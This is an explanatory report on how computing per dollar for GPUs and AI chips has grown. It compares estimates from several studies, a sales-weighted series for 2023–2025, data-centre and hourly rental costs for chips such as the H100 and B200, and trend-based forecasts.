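Gaming cards make up much of the data in the earlier studies. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, and 68 of their 102 chips had usable launch prices. For each number format, they used a chip's tensor-core speed if its tensor cores supported that format. Tensor-core speeds therefore enter the FP16 series in 2017 and the FP32 series in 2020, when Nvidia added the TF32 format.

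Computing per dollar grew 40.8% a year in FP16 and 31.3% in FP32. Using the doubled speeds for sparse matrices raises these rates to 49.7% and 39.6%. In the FP16 fit, the release date accounts for 90% of the variation in the logarithm of computing per dollar. It accounts for only 47% in Coyle and Hampton's fit to Epoch AI's 470 GPUs, which cover many more kinds of card.

Speed grew faster than computing per dollar because data-centre GPUs also became more expensive. FP32 speed rose 51.4% a year and launch prices rose 14.8%, so computing per dollar rose about 32% a year (1.514 / 1.148 ≈ 1.32). Del Sozzo and colleagues also fitted a line to the fastest GPU of each year. The price of these GPUs rose 22.7% a year, and their computing per dollar grew two to three percentage points more slowly than that of data-centre GPUs as a whole.

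Epoch AI also estimated more recently that the performance per dollar of AI chips improves by around 30% each year (Rahman, 2024). To compare leading data-centre GPUs, it divides the launch price of a whole eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so that the price includes the connections between the chips. It then adjusts for inflation with a producer price index instead of consumer prices.

Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their results with Epoch AI's newer figures, which show growth of 30% a year for both FP16 and FP32. Their FP32 rate is almost the same, but their FP16 rate is 11 percentage points higher. They attribute the FP16 difference to Epoch AI's method. Epoch AI covers about 170 devices of many kinds, so rarely used chips have a large influence on its trend. It also analyses tensor cores separately from ordinary units, which keeps the jump between them out of the growth rate.

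### The results in common units

The table converts every GPU result to growth in computing per dollar. "Cheapest" means the lowest price per FLOP/s at each date. The rates for Del Sozzo and colleagues exclude sparsity.

| Study and chips | Years | Prices | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Tenfold time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FP32** | | | | | |
| AI Impacts, cheapest | 2011–2020 | Retail | 15% | 5.1 | 17 |
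| AI Impacts, cheapest | 2007–2020 | Launch | 20% | 3.8 | 12.5 |
| Epoch AI, best value each month | 2006–2021 | Mixed sources | 26% | 2.95 | 9.8 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia data-centre | 2007–2025 | Launch | 31% | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Epoch AI, all | 2006–2021 | Mixed sources | 33% | 2.46 | 8.2 |
| Epoch AI, machine learning | 2006–2021 | Mixed sources | 40% | 2.07 | 6.9 |
| Median Group, Nvidia and AMD | To 2018 | Not stated by Epoch AI | 59% | 1.5 | 5.0 |
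| **FP16** | | | | | |
| AI Impacts, cheapest | 2015–2020 | Retail | 26% | 3.0 | 10 |
| AI Impacts, cheapest | 2014–2020 | Launch | 33% | 2.4 | 8 |
| Epoch AI, all with FP16 data | To 2021 | Mixed sources | 35% | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, including tensor cores | 2007–2025 | Launch | 41% | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| **FP16 fused multiply-add** | | | | | |
| AI Impacts, cheapest | 2015–2020 | Retail | 58% | 1.5 | 5 |
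| AI Impacts, cheapest | 2014–2020 | Launch | 78% | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Leading AI chips** | | | | | |
| Rahman | To 2024 | Launch | 30% | 2.6 | 8.8 |

### Why the estimates disagree

The largest differences come from precision and tensor cores. In AI Impacts' retail data, the growth rate rises from 15% a year for FP32 to 58% for FP16 fused multiply-add, although the study, the shops and most of the chips are the same. AI Impacts estimates that some GPUs with tensor cores offered roughly three times as much computing per dollar as existing ones. Its fused multiply-add data cover only five years, and at the fitted rate computing per dollar rose about tenfold in that time. Dividing out the factor of three leaves growth of about 26% a year, the same as AI Impacts' rate for ordinary FP16.

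The same jump affects the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, though less strongly because their period is longer. They estimate that FP16 hardware and tensor cores together raised FP16 speed by roughly a factor of ten. Growth of 40.8% a year comes to about 470-fold over 18 years, and dividing by ten leaves 47-fold, or about 24% a year. This correction is rough because the new features also affected prices. A fitted line also gives extra weight to a jump near the middle of the period, so the underlying rate could be below 20%.

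A developer who moved from FP32 on ordinary units to FP16 on tensor cores got the full gain, so an improvement of about 40% a year fairly describes the change in the cost of AI computing. For hardware at a fixed precision, about 30% a year is better supported, though even that figure includes the effect of TF32's arrival in Del Sozzo and colleagues' FP32 series.

Studies of different sets of chips can find similar growth in computing per dollar even when the price trends differ. Epoch AI found growth of 33% a year for all GPUs, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found 31% for data-centre GPUs. Prices hardly changed in Epoch AI's data, while data-centre GPUs became much faster and much more expensive. Baily and colleagues (2025), whose work Del Sozzo and colleagues discuss, used a broad mix of Nvidia and AMD GPUs and left out tensor cores. They found that speed rose 23% a year and prices fell 1%,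 so computing per dollar grew about 24% a year.

All these studies weight each GPU equally, regardless of how many were sold. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for 2023 to 2025 is weighted by sales, so it measures something different.

Cryptocurrency explains much less of the disagreement than the timing might suggest. The 2017 price rise came near the end of AI Impacts' retail data, so it should make progress look slower. But when AI Impacts left out the FP32 data after 2016, the estimated time for a tenfold fall in the price of computing only changed from 17 years to 16. The same test for FP16 is inconclusive because it uses only two years of data and its reported results are inconsistent. AI Impacts gives both a fall of 14% a year and a tenfold fall in 8 years, but at 14% a year a tenfold fall takes about 15 years.

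US consumer prices rose about 2.5% a year between 2007 and 2025. Adjusting for this modestly raises Del Sozzo and colleagues' rates, from 41% to about 44% a year for FP16 and from 31% to about 35% for FP32. The adjustment widens the gap with AI Impacts' results, which already allow for inflation.

The years covered also matter, because growth has not been constant. Coyle and Hampton refitted Epoch AI's data on 470 GPUs, allowing the slope to change in 2015. Computing per dollar grew 39% a year before 2015 and 21% a year after, a statistically significant slowdown. AI Impacts' launch-price data end in January 2020, after more than two years without a cheaper chip, which flattens the fitted trend. AI Impacts did not read this as a lasting slowdown, because its data were similarly flat between 2009 and 2011.

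Growth can also speed up over long periods. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* tests six historical series for storage, transmission and computing speed, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. The study rejects growth at a constant percentage rate in all six and finds the data consistent with shortening doubling times. Studies of different periods find both slowdowns and accelerations, so a straight trend line is best read as the average growth rate for the years it covers.

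### The Our World in Data chart

Many readers meet this trend through Our World in Data's chart *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). It plots GPUs from Epoch AI's hardware database, using their theoretical peak performance in FP32 and their launch prices in 2024 dollars. It includes only GPUs designed for machine learning or used to train AI models with more than a billion parameters. In October 2025, Our World in Data described the speeds as results of "AI-specific benchmark tests", but it had corrected the description by March 2026.

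Measuring performance in FP32 keeps old and new chips comparable, but it leaves out the gain from switching to FP16 on tensor cores. With that gain included, the improvement from the K40 to the H100 is 42-fold instead of threefold. The chart also omits Google's TPUs and the cost of electricity, cooling and buildings.

Our World in Data adjusts for inflation with the US consumer price index because no comprehensive price index exists for AI goods and services. The adjusted price therefore measures how much else a buyer could have bought with the money.

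Our World in Data uses a different set of chips in its text than in its chart. Its 2025 article on the growth of AI models, *Scaling up*, reports that computing per dollar doubles roughly every 2.5 years for the GPUs used in training. This figure comes from Epoch AI's 2022 study, where it describes all 470 GPUs, including gaming cards. For the 26 GPUs that Epoch AI linked to machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years.

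## Computing per dollar weighted by actual chip sales, 2023 to 2025

A trend line through product launches gives every chip one point, however many were sold. In the third quarter of 2024, buyers spent about $23 billion on Nvidia's H100 and H200 and about $0.5 billion on Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2, which offered roughly five or six times as much performance per dollar. Epoch AI sorts that quarter's chip sales into five groups. Their unweighted average performance per dollar is 2.6 times that of an H100 at its 2025 price. Weighting each group by spending lowers the average to 1.03 times.

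Launch dates also distort the timing. Nvidia was shipping the H100 by October 2022, but spending on the H100 and H200 did not peak until two years later. A sales-weighted series avoids this distortion by counting chips when they were bought rather than when they first became available.

### How the series works

For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold and divides it by all the money spent on them:

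performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

Performance here is total processing performance (TPP), which is speed multiplied by the number of bits. The result equals the chips' average performance per dollar, weighted by each chip's share of spending. Cheap chips therefore count for less than they would if weighted by units sold. In the last quarter of 2025, Trainium2 accounted for 2% of spending, but at about $4,000 each that was some 335,000 chips, almost half the number of Nvidia's GB300.

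The series covers 24 chips: seven each from Nvidia and AMD, six from Google, two from Huawei, and one each from Amazon and the Chinese designer Cambricon. It leaves out Amazon's older chips, because no price was available, and chips from smaller makers such as Intel, Groq and Cerebras. It starts in 2023 because earlier sales data are sparse.

Epoch AI prices each chip at its estimate of what buyers paid when the chip began to ship in volume. Where it has only a low and a high figure, it uses their geometric mean, the square root of their product. The range is $33,000–42,000 for Nvidia's GB200 and $38,000–49,000 for the GB300, both from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100. Google's and Amazon's chips are priced at roughly what the companies pay their suppliers, about $4,100 for a TPU v6e. Only the H100's price changes over time, from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000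 in 2025.

Epoch AI then uses the US consumer price index to convert each quarter's spending into late-2025 dollars. A chip whose price stays constant therefore provides slightly more computing per dollar every quarter. Nvidia's older A100, for example, rises from 0.63 to 0.65 during 2023 without a price cut.

### The first and last quarters

Epoch AI expresses performance per dollar as a multiple of an H100 at its 2025 price. In the first quarter of 2023, the A100 scored 0.63 on spending of $0.76 billion, the H100 0.80 on $1.83 billion and all other chips 1.28 on $1.19 billion:

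(0.63 × 0.76 + 0.80 × 1.83 + 1.28 × 1.19) / (0.76 + 1.83 + 1.19) = 3.47 / 3.78 ≈ 0.92

The table gives the same calculation for the last quarter of 2025.

| Chip | Performance per dollar | Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Share of spending | Performance × spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100/H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1% | 0.6 |
| GB200 | 1.76 | 15.51 | 26% | 27.3 |
| GB300 | 2.33 | 32.03 | 53% | 74.6 |
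| Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.34 | 2% | 5.9 |
| TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.63 | 3% | 9.6 |
| Other | 2.42 | 9.00 | 15% | 21.8 |
| All chips | 2.3 | 60.12 | 100% | 139.8 |

Average computing per dollar rose about 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, which is 40% a year. Epoch AI reports a higher figure, 49% a year, because it fits a line to the logarithms of all twelve quarterly values. That line is steeper than a line from the first quarter to the last because most of the rise came in one burst, with flatter stretches on either side. The 90% confidence interval for the fitted growth rate is 36% to 66%, and the doubling time is 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3). Without the inflation adjustment, growth is 45% a year.

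### A flat start and a sudden rise

Applying the formula to every quarter shows the burst. Blackwell's share is the GB200 and GB300 together.

| Quarter | Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Blackwell's share | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2023 Q2 | 7.7 | 0% | 0.87 |
| 2023 Q3 | 11.9 | 0% | 0.87 |
| 2023 Q4 | 15.5 | 0% | 0.89 |
| 2024 Q1 | 22.4 | 0% | 0.94 |
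| 2024 Q2 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q3 | 32.4 | 0% | 1.03 |
| 2024 Q4 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q1 | 42.0 | 47% | 1.60 |
| 2025 Q2 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q3 | 50.9 | 72% | 2.27 |
| 2025 Q4 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew 6% a year up to mid-2024. It then doubled in the year to mid-2025, as most spending shifted to Blackwell chips. In the final quarter it rose by 2%.

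Computing per dollar was flat at first because two changes in spending roughly offset each other. Buyers were switching from the A100 to the H100, which had about three times the TPP at about two and a half times the price, so they got only about a quarter more computing per dollar. At the same time, the "other" group, which included Google's TPUs and offered more computing per dollar than either chip, shrank from 31% of spending to 13% during 2023 as demand for the H100 surged.

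A weaker chip, Nvidia's H20, also lowered the average in 2024. Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market, cutting its performance to comply with US export controls, and it scored only 0.31. It accounted for about a tenth of spending from the second quarter of 2024 until the US government blocked its export in April 2025. Its removal then raised the average without any chip improving. The H20 affects the shape of the curve more than its slope, though, since the same fit without it gives 51% a year.

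### Cheaper chips and newer chips

The H100's own score rose from 0.80 to 1.00 over the period, a gain of 25%. About 15% came from the assumed price cut and the rest from inflation. The effect on the average is smaller because H100s made up less than half of spending at the start.

If buyers in late 2025 had bought the same chips as in early 2023, in the same proportions, the lower H100 price would have raised average performance per dollar by about 7% and inflation would have added 8%, for a combined increase of 16%. The average actually rose by about 150%, so the change in what people bought accounts for a further factor of 2.2.

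Nvidia raised prices with each generation, but raised performance by more. A GB200 costs about 1.4 times as much as an H100 did in 2025 and has about 2.5 times the TPP. Epoch AI compares the GB300 with Nvidia's P100 of 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after adjusting for inflation and has roughly 200 times the performance, so it provides about 37 times the performance per dollar.

A 37-fold gain over nine years is also 49% a year, but the match is partly coincidence. The P100 had no tensor cores, which quadrupled FP16 speed on the A100. Without that factor of four, growth is about 28% a year, close to Rahman's earlier estimate of 30% for leading chips.

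Even the fast growth in performance per dollar from 2023 to 2025 explains only a small part of the increase in computing. Buyers acquired about 12 times as much performance in 2025 as in 2023, because spending rose fivefold and performance per dollar rose by a factor of about 2.4.

### How much weight 49% a year can bear

The twelve quarters include only one full change of chip generation, so the fitted growth rate depends heavily on the dates chosen. The same fit gives 10% a year if it stops in the third quarter of 2024 and 83% a year if it starts in 2024. Epoch AI calculates its confidence interval by resampling the quarters, so the interval measures how far they scatter around the line. It provides little information about whether the next change of generation will happen as quickly or raise computing per dollar as much.

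The choice of numerical precision matters almost as much. The GB300's score of 2.33 appears to rest on its unusually high speed with 4-bit numbers (FP4). At its 8-bit speed, the chip would have to cost about $28,000 to get the same score, far below Epoch AI's price range. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the series, counts computing power in 8-bit operations instead. According to its documentation, the choice rarely matters, but the GB300 is an exception. Its score would be about 1.5 at 8-bit speed, lower than that of the cheaper GB200. The average for late 2025 would then drop from 2.3 to 1.9, and the growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year. The lower rate is the better guide for a developer who trains in 8 or 16 bits.

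Prices are uncertain too, and they affect Nvidia's unit counts because Epoch AI divides the company's revenue by an estimated price. This gives 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, while Huang put the number at 3 million. If the revenue estimate is right and Nvidia sold the same chips at lower prices, their performance per dollar was about 18% higher than the series shows. The difference would be smaller if the extra units were weaker Blackwell models.

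Huang's figures have already influenced the assumed H100 price. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, fixing a code error in January 2026 raised the estimated number of H100s and H200s above what Nvidia had disclosed, so the researchers raised their price assumptions slightly to compensate. Most other chips keep a single price throughout, so if sellers cut prices as those chips age, the method understates the gain from cheaper hardware.

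Peak performance could bias the trend in either direction, depending on the work. Epoch AI considers comparisons based on peak speed most accurate for training, but they can miss much of the improvement in running finished models. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, used Epoch AI's newer index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The same chips supplied both, so performance per dollar for running agents grew faster than the peak figures indicate.

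### What happens if buyers leave Nvidia

Nvidia's chips accounted for about 80% of spending in late 2025, at prices that include Nvidia's large profit margin. Google's and Amazon's chips are counted near cost and have a surprisingly large effect on the trend. Leaving out Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2, which never accounted for more than 9% of spending in a quarter, lowers growth in computing per dollar from 49% to 40% a year.

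These chips would lose much of their lead if their prices included a margin similar to Nvidia's. A TPU v6e costs about $1,750 to make. With the same markup as Nvidia's B200, it would sell for about $9,600, and its score would fall from 5.88 to 2.5, only slightly above the GB300's.

A shift away from Nvidia would therefore raise the measured average even if no chip improved. Moving 10% of spending in the last quarter of 2025 from the GB300 to the TPU v6e would have raised the average from 2.3 to 2.7. That 15% gain equals more than four months of growth at the fitted rate. Each dollar moved raises the average only once, so growth would slow again once spending stopped shifting. Google does save on hardware, although the TPU's price excludes what Google spends on designing the chip.

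The shift has accelerated. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power grew faster than the number of chips, doubling over the same period, because a larger share were more powerful models.

Many of the new TPU buyers are outside Google. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Google would start selling whole TPU systems to other companies and that Anthropic would take at least a million chips. In October 2026, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that OpenAI also planned to buy TPUs and that about $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments were tied to TPUs.

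Outside TPU customers pay Google's margin as well as Broadcom's. Epoch AI plans to switch to the average price that all TPU customers pay, which will lower the TPU's computing per dollar as outside sales grow. This will offset part of the gain from the changing mix of chips sold. Extending the 2023–2025 trend with TPUs still priced at Google's cost would overstate the computing per dollar that outside buyers get.

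Benchmarks also suggest a narrower gap for these buyers. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, compare the cost of generating text on different chips, including owning and running the hardware, and find that it is about the same on TPUs and Amazon's newer Trainium3 as on the GB300, and sometimes lower. On Epoch AI's measure, the TPU v6e offers two and a half times as much computing per dollar as the GB300.

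## The cost of a GPU by the hour

Many AI developers rent GPUs by the hour instead of buying them. The rent has to cover the chip and everything needed to run it, from the server to the electricity, and it includes whatever profit the market allows. For an H100 on a one-year contract, the rent fell by more than 40% between early 2023 and late 2025. It then rose sharply in 2026, although new chips still gave buyers more computing per dollar than old ones.

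### From purchase price to hourly cost

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The gigawatt is the power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling. Epoch AI assumes that the owner is a hyperscaler, a giant cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, and that the servers contain Nvidia's GB200 chips.

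To add the two amounts, Epoch AI converts the up-front cost into a yearly one by multiplying the price of servers and network equipment by 0.24 and the price of the building by 0.13. These factors spread the price over the years of service and add the return that lenders and shareholders expect. The building's factor is lower because the building lasts longer. At $37,000, the middle of Epoch AI's price range, a GB200 costs about $8,900 a year, or $1.02 for every hour of the year.

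The whole site costs $8.5 billion a year. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), 50 megawatts is enough for about 24,000 GB300s, which comes to 480,000 per gigawatt. That is a slightly newer chip than the one in Epoch AI's model, so the hourly cost is only approximate:

$8.5 billion / (480,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours) ≈ $2.02 per GPU-hour

| Cost | Billion dollars a year | Share | Dollars per GPU-hour |
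|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the GPUs | 5.1 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Network | 0.7 | 8% | 0.17 |
| Building and power connection | 1.8 | 21% | 0.43 |
| Running costs | 0.9 | 11% | 0.21 |
| Total | 8.5 | 100% | 2.02 |

Epoch AI's rounded totals imply the split between network and building, so those two rows are rough. Electricity makes up most of the running costs. Epoch AI assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents:

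1 million kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million a year

The other $300 million or so pays for staff, maintenance, taxes, land and water. Free electricity would lower the hourly cost by only about 14 cents.

Hardware prices affect the hourly cost much more. Epoch AI's database of large data centres uses a higher typical figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for hardware. With the same yearly factors, that would raise the cost to about $2.36 an hour.

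### Years of service, idle time and margin

The largest uncertainty is how long the servers stay useful. Epoch AI calculates that the site would cost about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. Per GPU, that is $3.09 or $1.66 an hour. Owners have an interest in assuming a long life because it makes their yearly costs look smaller. In 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating their profits this way (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). The H100's rents in 2026, four years after its launch, support the longer estimates so far.

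Idle time also raises the cost, because a GPU that nobody rents still loses value. The $2.02 figure holds only if customers pay for every hour. If they pay for 80% of the hours, the owner has to charge $2.53 an hour to cover the same costs.

Epoch AI's factors already include an ordinary return on capital, so an owner who charged exactly $2.02 an hour would earn that return. Rental companies aim for more, and SemiAnalysis reports that four- or five-year contracts usually secure a return of 10% to 20% a year on the whole project. Smaller companies probably also pay more than a hyperscaler for chips and loans, so $2.02 is a low estimate for much of the rental market.

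### Memory's share of the cost of a chip

The most expensive part of the chip is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025 for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The share for the silicon that does the arithmetic stayed at 13–14%, while the share for packaging, which joins the processor and the memory, fell from 19% to 15%. Memory's share in late 2025 could be as low as 54% if memory costs were at the bottom of their plausible range and all other component costs at the top, or as high as 73% in the reverse case.

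Total spending on components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI explains that these figures cover only the cost of producing the chips. They exclude servers, networks, buildings and Nvidia's margin.

Memory makes up a much smaller share of the selling price than of the production cost. A B200 costs about $6,400 to produce and sells for $30,000–40,000. If memory accounts for 63% of the production cost, it costs about $4,000, or 10–13% of the selling price. If memory became 50% more expensive and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, the chip's price would rise by about 6%.

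Servers also contain ordinary memory, and its price rose much faster. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types were on course to reach four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. Some rental companies then delayed or cancelled new clusters, which left fewer GPUs for rent.

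### What a quoted rent refers to

An hourly price can be either the price advertised or the price a customer paid, and the terms behind it vary widely. Advertised prices are the easiest to collect, but there may be no one renting at them. *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026) describes an index of transaction prices from the trading platform Ornn. The index's publishers say they use only completed transactions.

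On-demand customers pay by the hour and can stop whenever they like. Providers usually keep this price fixed for months, even as the share of GPUs in use changes, then adjust it in one step. Spot capacity is often cheaper because the provider can take it back at short notice, but some publishers use "spot" for any immediate rental without a long commitment. Contract customers commit for months or years, often pay part of the total in advance and negotiate the rate privately. According to SemiAnalysis, contracts account for most rentals by value, so an index of advertised on-demand prices can miss most of the market.

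Measures of the H100's rental price can differ widely. For mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a transaction index of $2.74 an hour and a median advertised rate of $3.53, which is 29% higher. The index covers neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, and gives more weight to larger rentals. The median comes from 36 on-demand rates advertised by 34 providers, so a small provider counts about as much as a large one. The index was also a reading at one moment, while the median was a preliminary figure for a week. Because of these differences, the 29% gap does not measure the discount that customers negotiate.

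CF Benchmarks, which has designed its own H100 index, notes that no single reference price is widely established. More publishers are now trying to supply one. 吳 (2026) reports in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* that S&P Global's commodity-price service Platts began publishing 16 daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips on 1 December 2026. Platts assesses on-demand and interruptible rentals separately and gives each price both per GPU-hour and per million tokens of output.

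### H100 rents from 2023 to 2025

The longest public series comes from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The index combines prices from cloud companies and marketplaces, with extra weight for hyperscalers, and adds survey data on contracts. The contract column gives the price range for the middle half of one-year deals, based on data SemiAnalysis collects from more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers.

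| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| 2024 Q2 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| 2024 Q4 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| 2025 Q2 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| December 2025 | $2.81 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–2.00 |
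| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |

The middle of the contract range fell from $3.05 in early 2023 to about $1.73 in December 2025, a drop of 43%, or about 19% a year. The composite index fell by 58% over a slightly shorter period. A renter who kept using the same chip on one-year contracts therefore got about 23% more computing per dollar each year.

Competition explains more of the fall in rental prices than cheaper chips do. SemiAnalysis says rental companies had plenty of GPUs and cut prices to keep them in use before Blackwell chips arrived. Epoch AI estimates that the H100's purchase price fell by only 13% between 2023 and 2025, so cheaper chips explain little of the drop.

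By October 2025, H100 rental prices had little margin left to cut. At $26,000 per chip, plus 38% for the server and networking parts, an H100 cost about $0.98 an hour by Epoch AI's method. The building and running costs would add less than the $0.64 in the table for Blackwell, since an H100 draws less power. The total is therefore at most about $1.60 an hour before any idle time, compared with $1.70 at the middle of the contract range.

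### The rise in 2026

The middle of the one-year contract range for H100s rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although most people in the market had expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips became available. On-demand H100s sold out in February. The composite index did not reflect the shortage and stayed between $2.80 and $2.84.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand. People were using AI agents that work through many steps and generate far more text than chatbots, and image and video generators were also becoming popular. Anthropic's annualised revenue nearly tripled in one quarter, to more than $25 billion. Supply could not increase quickly. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, and AI companies were renewing their H100 contracts instead of returning the chips to the market. Some renewals were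 at the same rate as two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis helps to arrange such deals and sells data on them, so it knows the market well but has a commercial interest in it.

The shortage of new chips also raised the value of old ones. 정 reports that companies unable to get enough of Nvidia's latest chips were turning to the H100. Its price on Ornn rose 22% in a month, from $2.69 to $3.28 on 7 September. The price fluctuated between about $2.50 and more than $3 during that month, so part of the rise may have been short-term volatility.

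Newer chips became more expensive to rent too. The index publisher Silicon Data found that the spot rent of a B200 was 28% higher in November than in May, a larger rise than for the H100 or the older A100, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Over the same months, 12-month B200 contracts rose 22% in price and 24-month contracts 14%. The smaller rise for longer contracts would make sense if renters and owners expected the shortage to ease.

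There is strong evidence that GPU rents rose over 2026 as a whole, but reports from late in the year do not settle whether they had peaked. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in late November. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers suggest that some start-ups had committed to more capacity than they could use. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows rents rising for three of four Nvidia chips in the week to 28 November, including a 14.7% rise for the H200.

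### An H100 and a B200 compared

For a renter, computing per dollar is the number of operations a chip can perform in an hour divided by the hourly rent. On Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page, which also lists the firm's GPU indexes, an H100 cost $3.10 an hour and a B200 $6.94 around 21 November 2026. Their peak speeds in FP16 without sparsity are 989 trillion and about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s:

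H100: 989 × 10^12 × 3,600 / 3.10 ≈ 1.15 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar

B200: 2,250 × 10^12 × 3,600 / 6.94 ≈ 1.17 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar

The B200 was less than 2% cheaper per operation, too little to matter given the uncertainty in the prices. Huang quoted 20,000 trillion FLOP/s for the B200 in FP4 with sparsity, which would imply 2,500 trillion in FP16 without sparsity. At that speed, the B200 would perform 13% more operations per dollar.

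At the lower speed, a B200 has 2.28 times the performance of an H100, so it is cheaper per operation only when its rent is less than 2.28 times as high. Other price series give different answers:

| Prices | Date in 2026 | H100 | B200 | B200 rent relative to H100 | B200 FLOP per dollar relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, composite | March (H100), April (B200) | $2.80 | $3.68 | 1.31 | 1.73 |
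| Ornn | 7 September | $3.28 | $6.75 | 2.06 | 1.11 |
| Silicon Data | About 21 November | $3.10 | $6.94 | 2.24 | 1.02 |
| EconoTimes, implied | 28 November | $2.95 | $9.52 | 3.23 | 0.70 |

The rows use different methods, so they do not form a trend. But Silicon Data's own figures show that rents for the newer B200 rose faster than H100 rents after May, so the B200 lost some of its advantage. By November it had little or no advantage left for 16-bit work.

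Renters still had reason to pay for a B200 because it can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which an H100 cannot. This doubles the B200's speed again for models that remain accurate at that precision. At Silicon Data's prices, a B200 in FP4 performs about twice as many operations per dollar as an H100 in FP8. SemiAnalysis finds that large mixture-of-experts models run best on the newest systems, but that H100s can still offer the best value for training.

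### Why rents can rise while chips improve

A B300 can offer a buyer more computing per dollar than an H100 but offer a renter less. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives median asking prices in 2026 of $324,438 for a new server with eight H100s and $544,280 for one with eight B300s. The B300 server costs 1.68 times as much and is 2.27 times as fast in FP8, so a buyer gets about 35% more computing per dollar. Silicon Data reported a rent of $7.59 an hour for a B300, 2.45 times that of an H100, so a renter got about 7% less computing per dollar from the B300.

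Nvidia and the server makers charge for equipment that will work for years, but the rent depends on how many GPUs are available this month and how much customers will pay for them. Memory makers, chip factories and builders need months or years to add capacity, so a surge in demand raises rents long before it produces more GPUs. Owners of existing chips keep the increase as margin. A B200 rents for $6.94 an hour, more than three times the $2.02 an hour that a Blackwell GPU costs in Epoch AI's model. Short rentals have higher prices and the model assumes a hyperscaler's costs, but even if customers paid for only 60% of the hours, about half of the rent would be margin.

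High rents also encourage owners to buy more hardware. SemiAnalysis expected this to tighten supply at first, as rental companies rushed to order servers before prices rose further. Once those servers are running, their owners compete for the same customers, as H100 owners did in 2024 and 2025. Renters then begin to get the improvement in computing per dollar that buyers have already had.

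## Forecasting computing per dollar from past trends

The simplest forecast of computing per dollar extends the fitted trend line. If computing per dollar doubles every d years, a dollar buys 2^(t/d) times as much computing after t years. Over ten years, a doubling time of 2.5 years gives a 16-fold gain. A doubling time of 1.7 years, the rate for AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, gives about 59-fold. Over 20 years, the gains are 256-fold and about 3,500-fold.

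Over a long period, an error in the doubling time matters more than an error in the starting value, because its effect on the forecast grows every year. A forecast that starts at half the true value but has the right doubling time stays too low by a factor of two, which is one doubling time's worth of progress.

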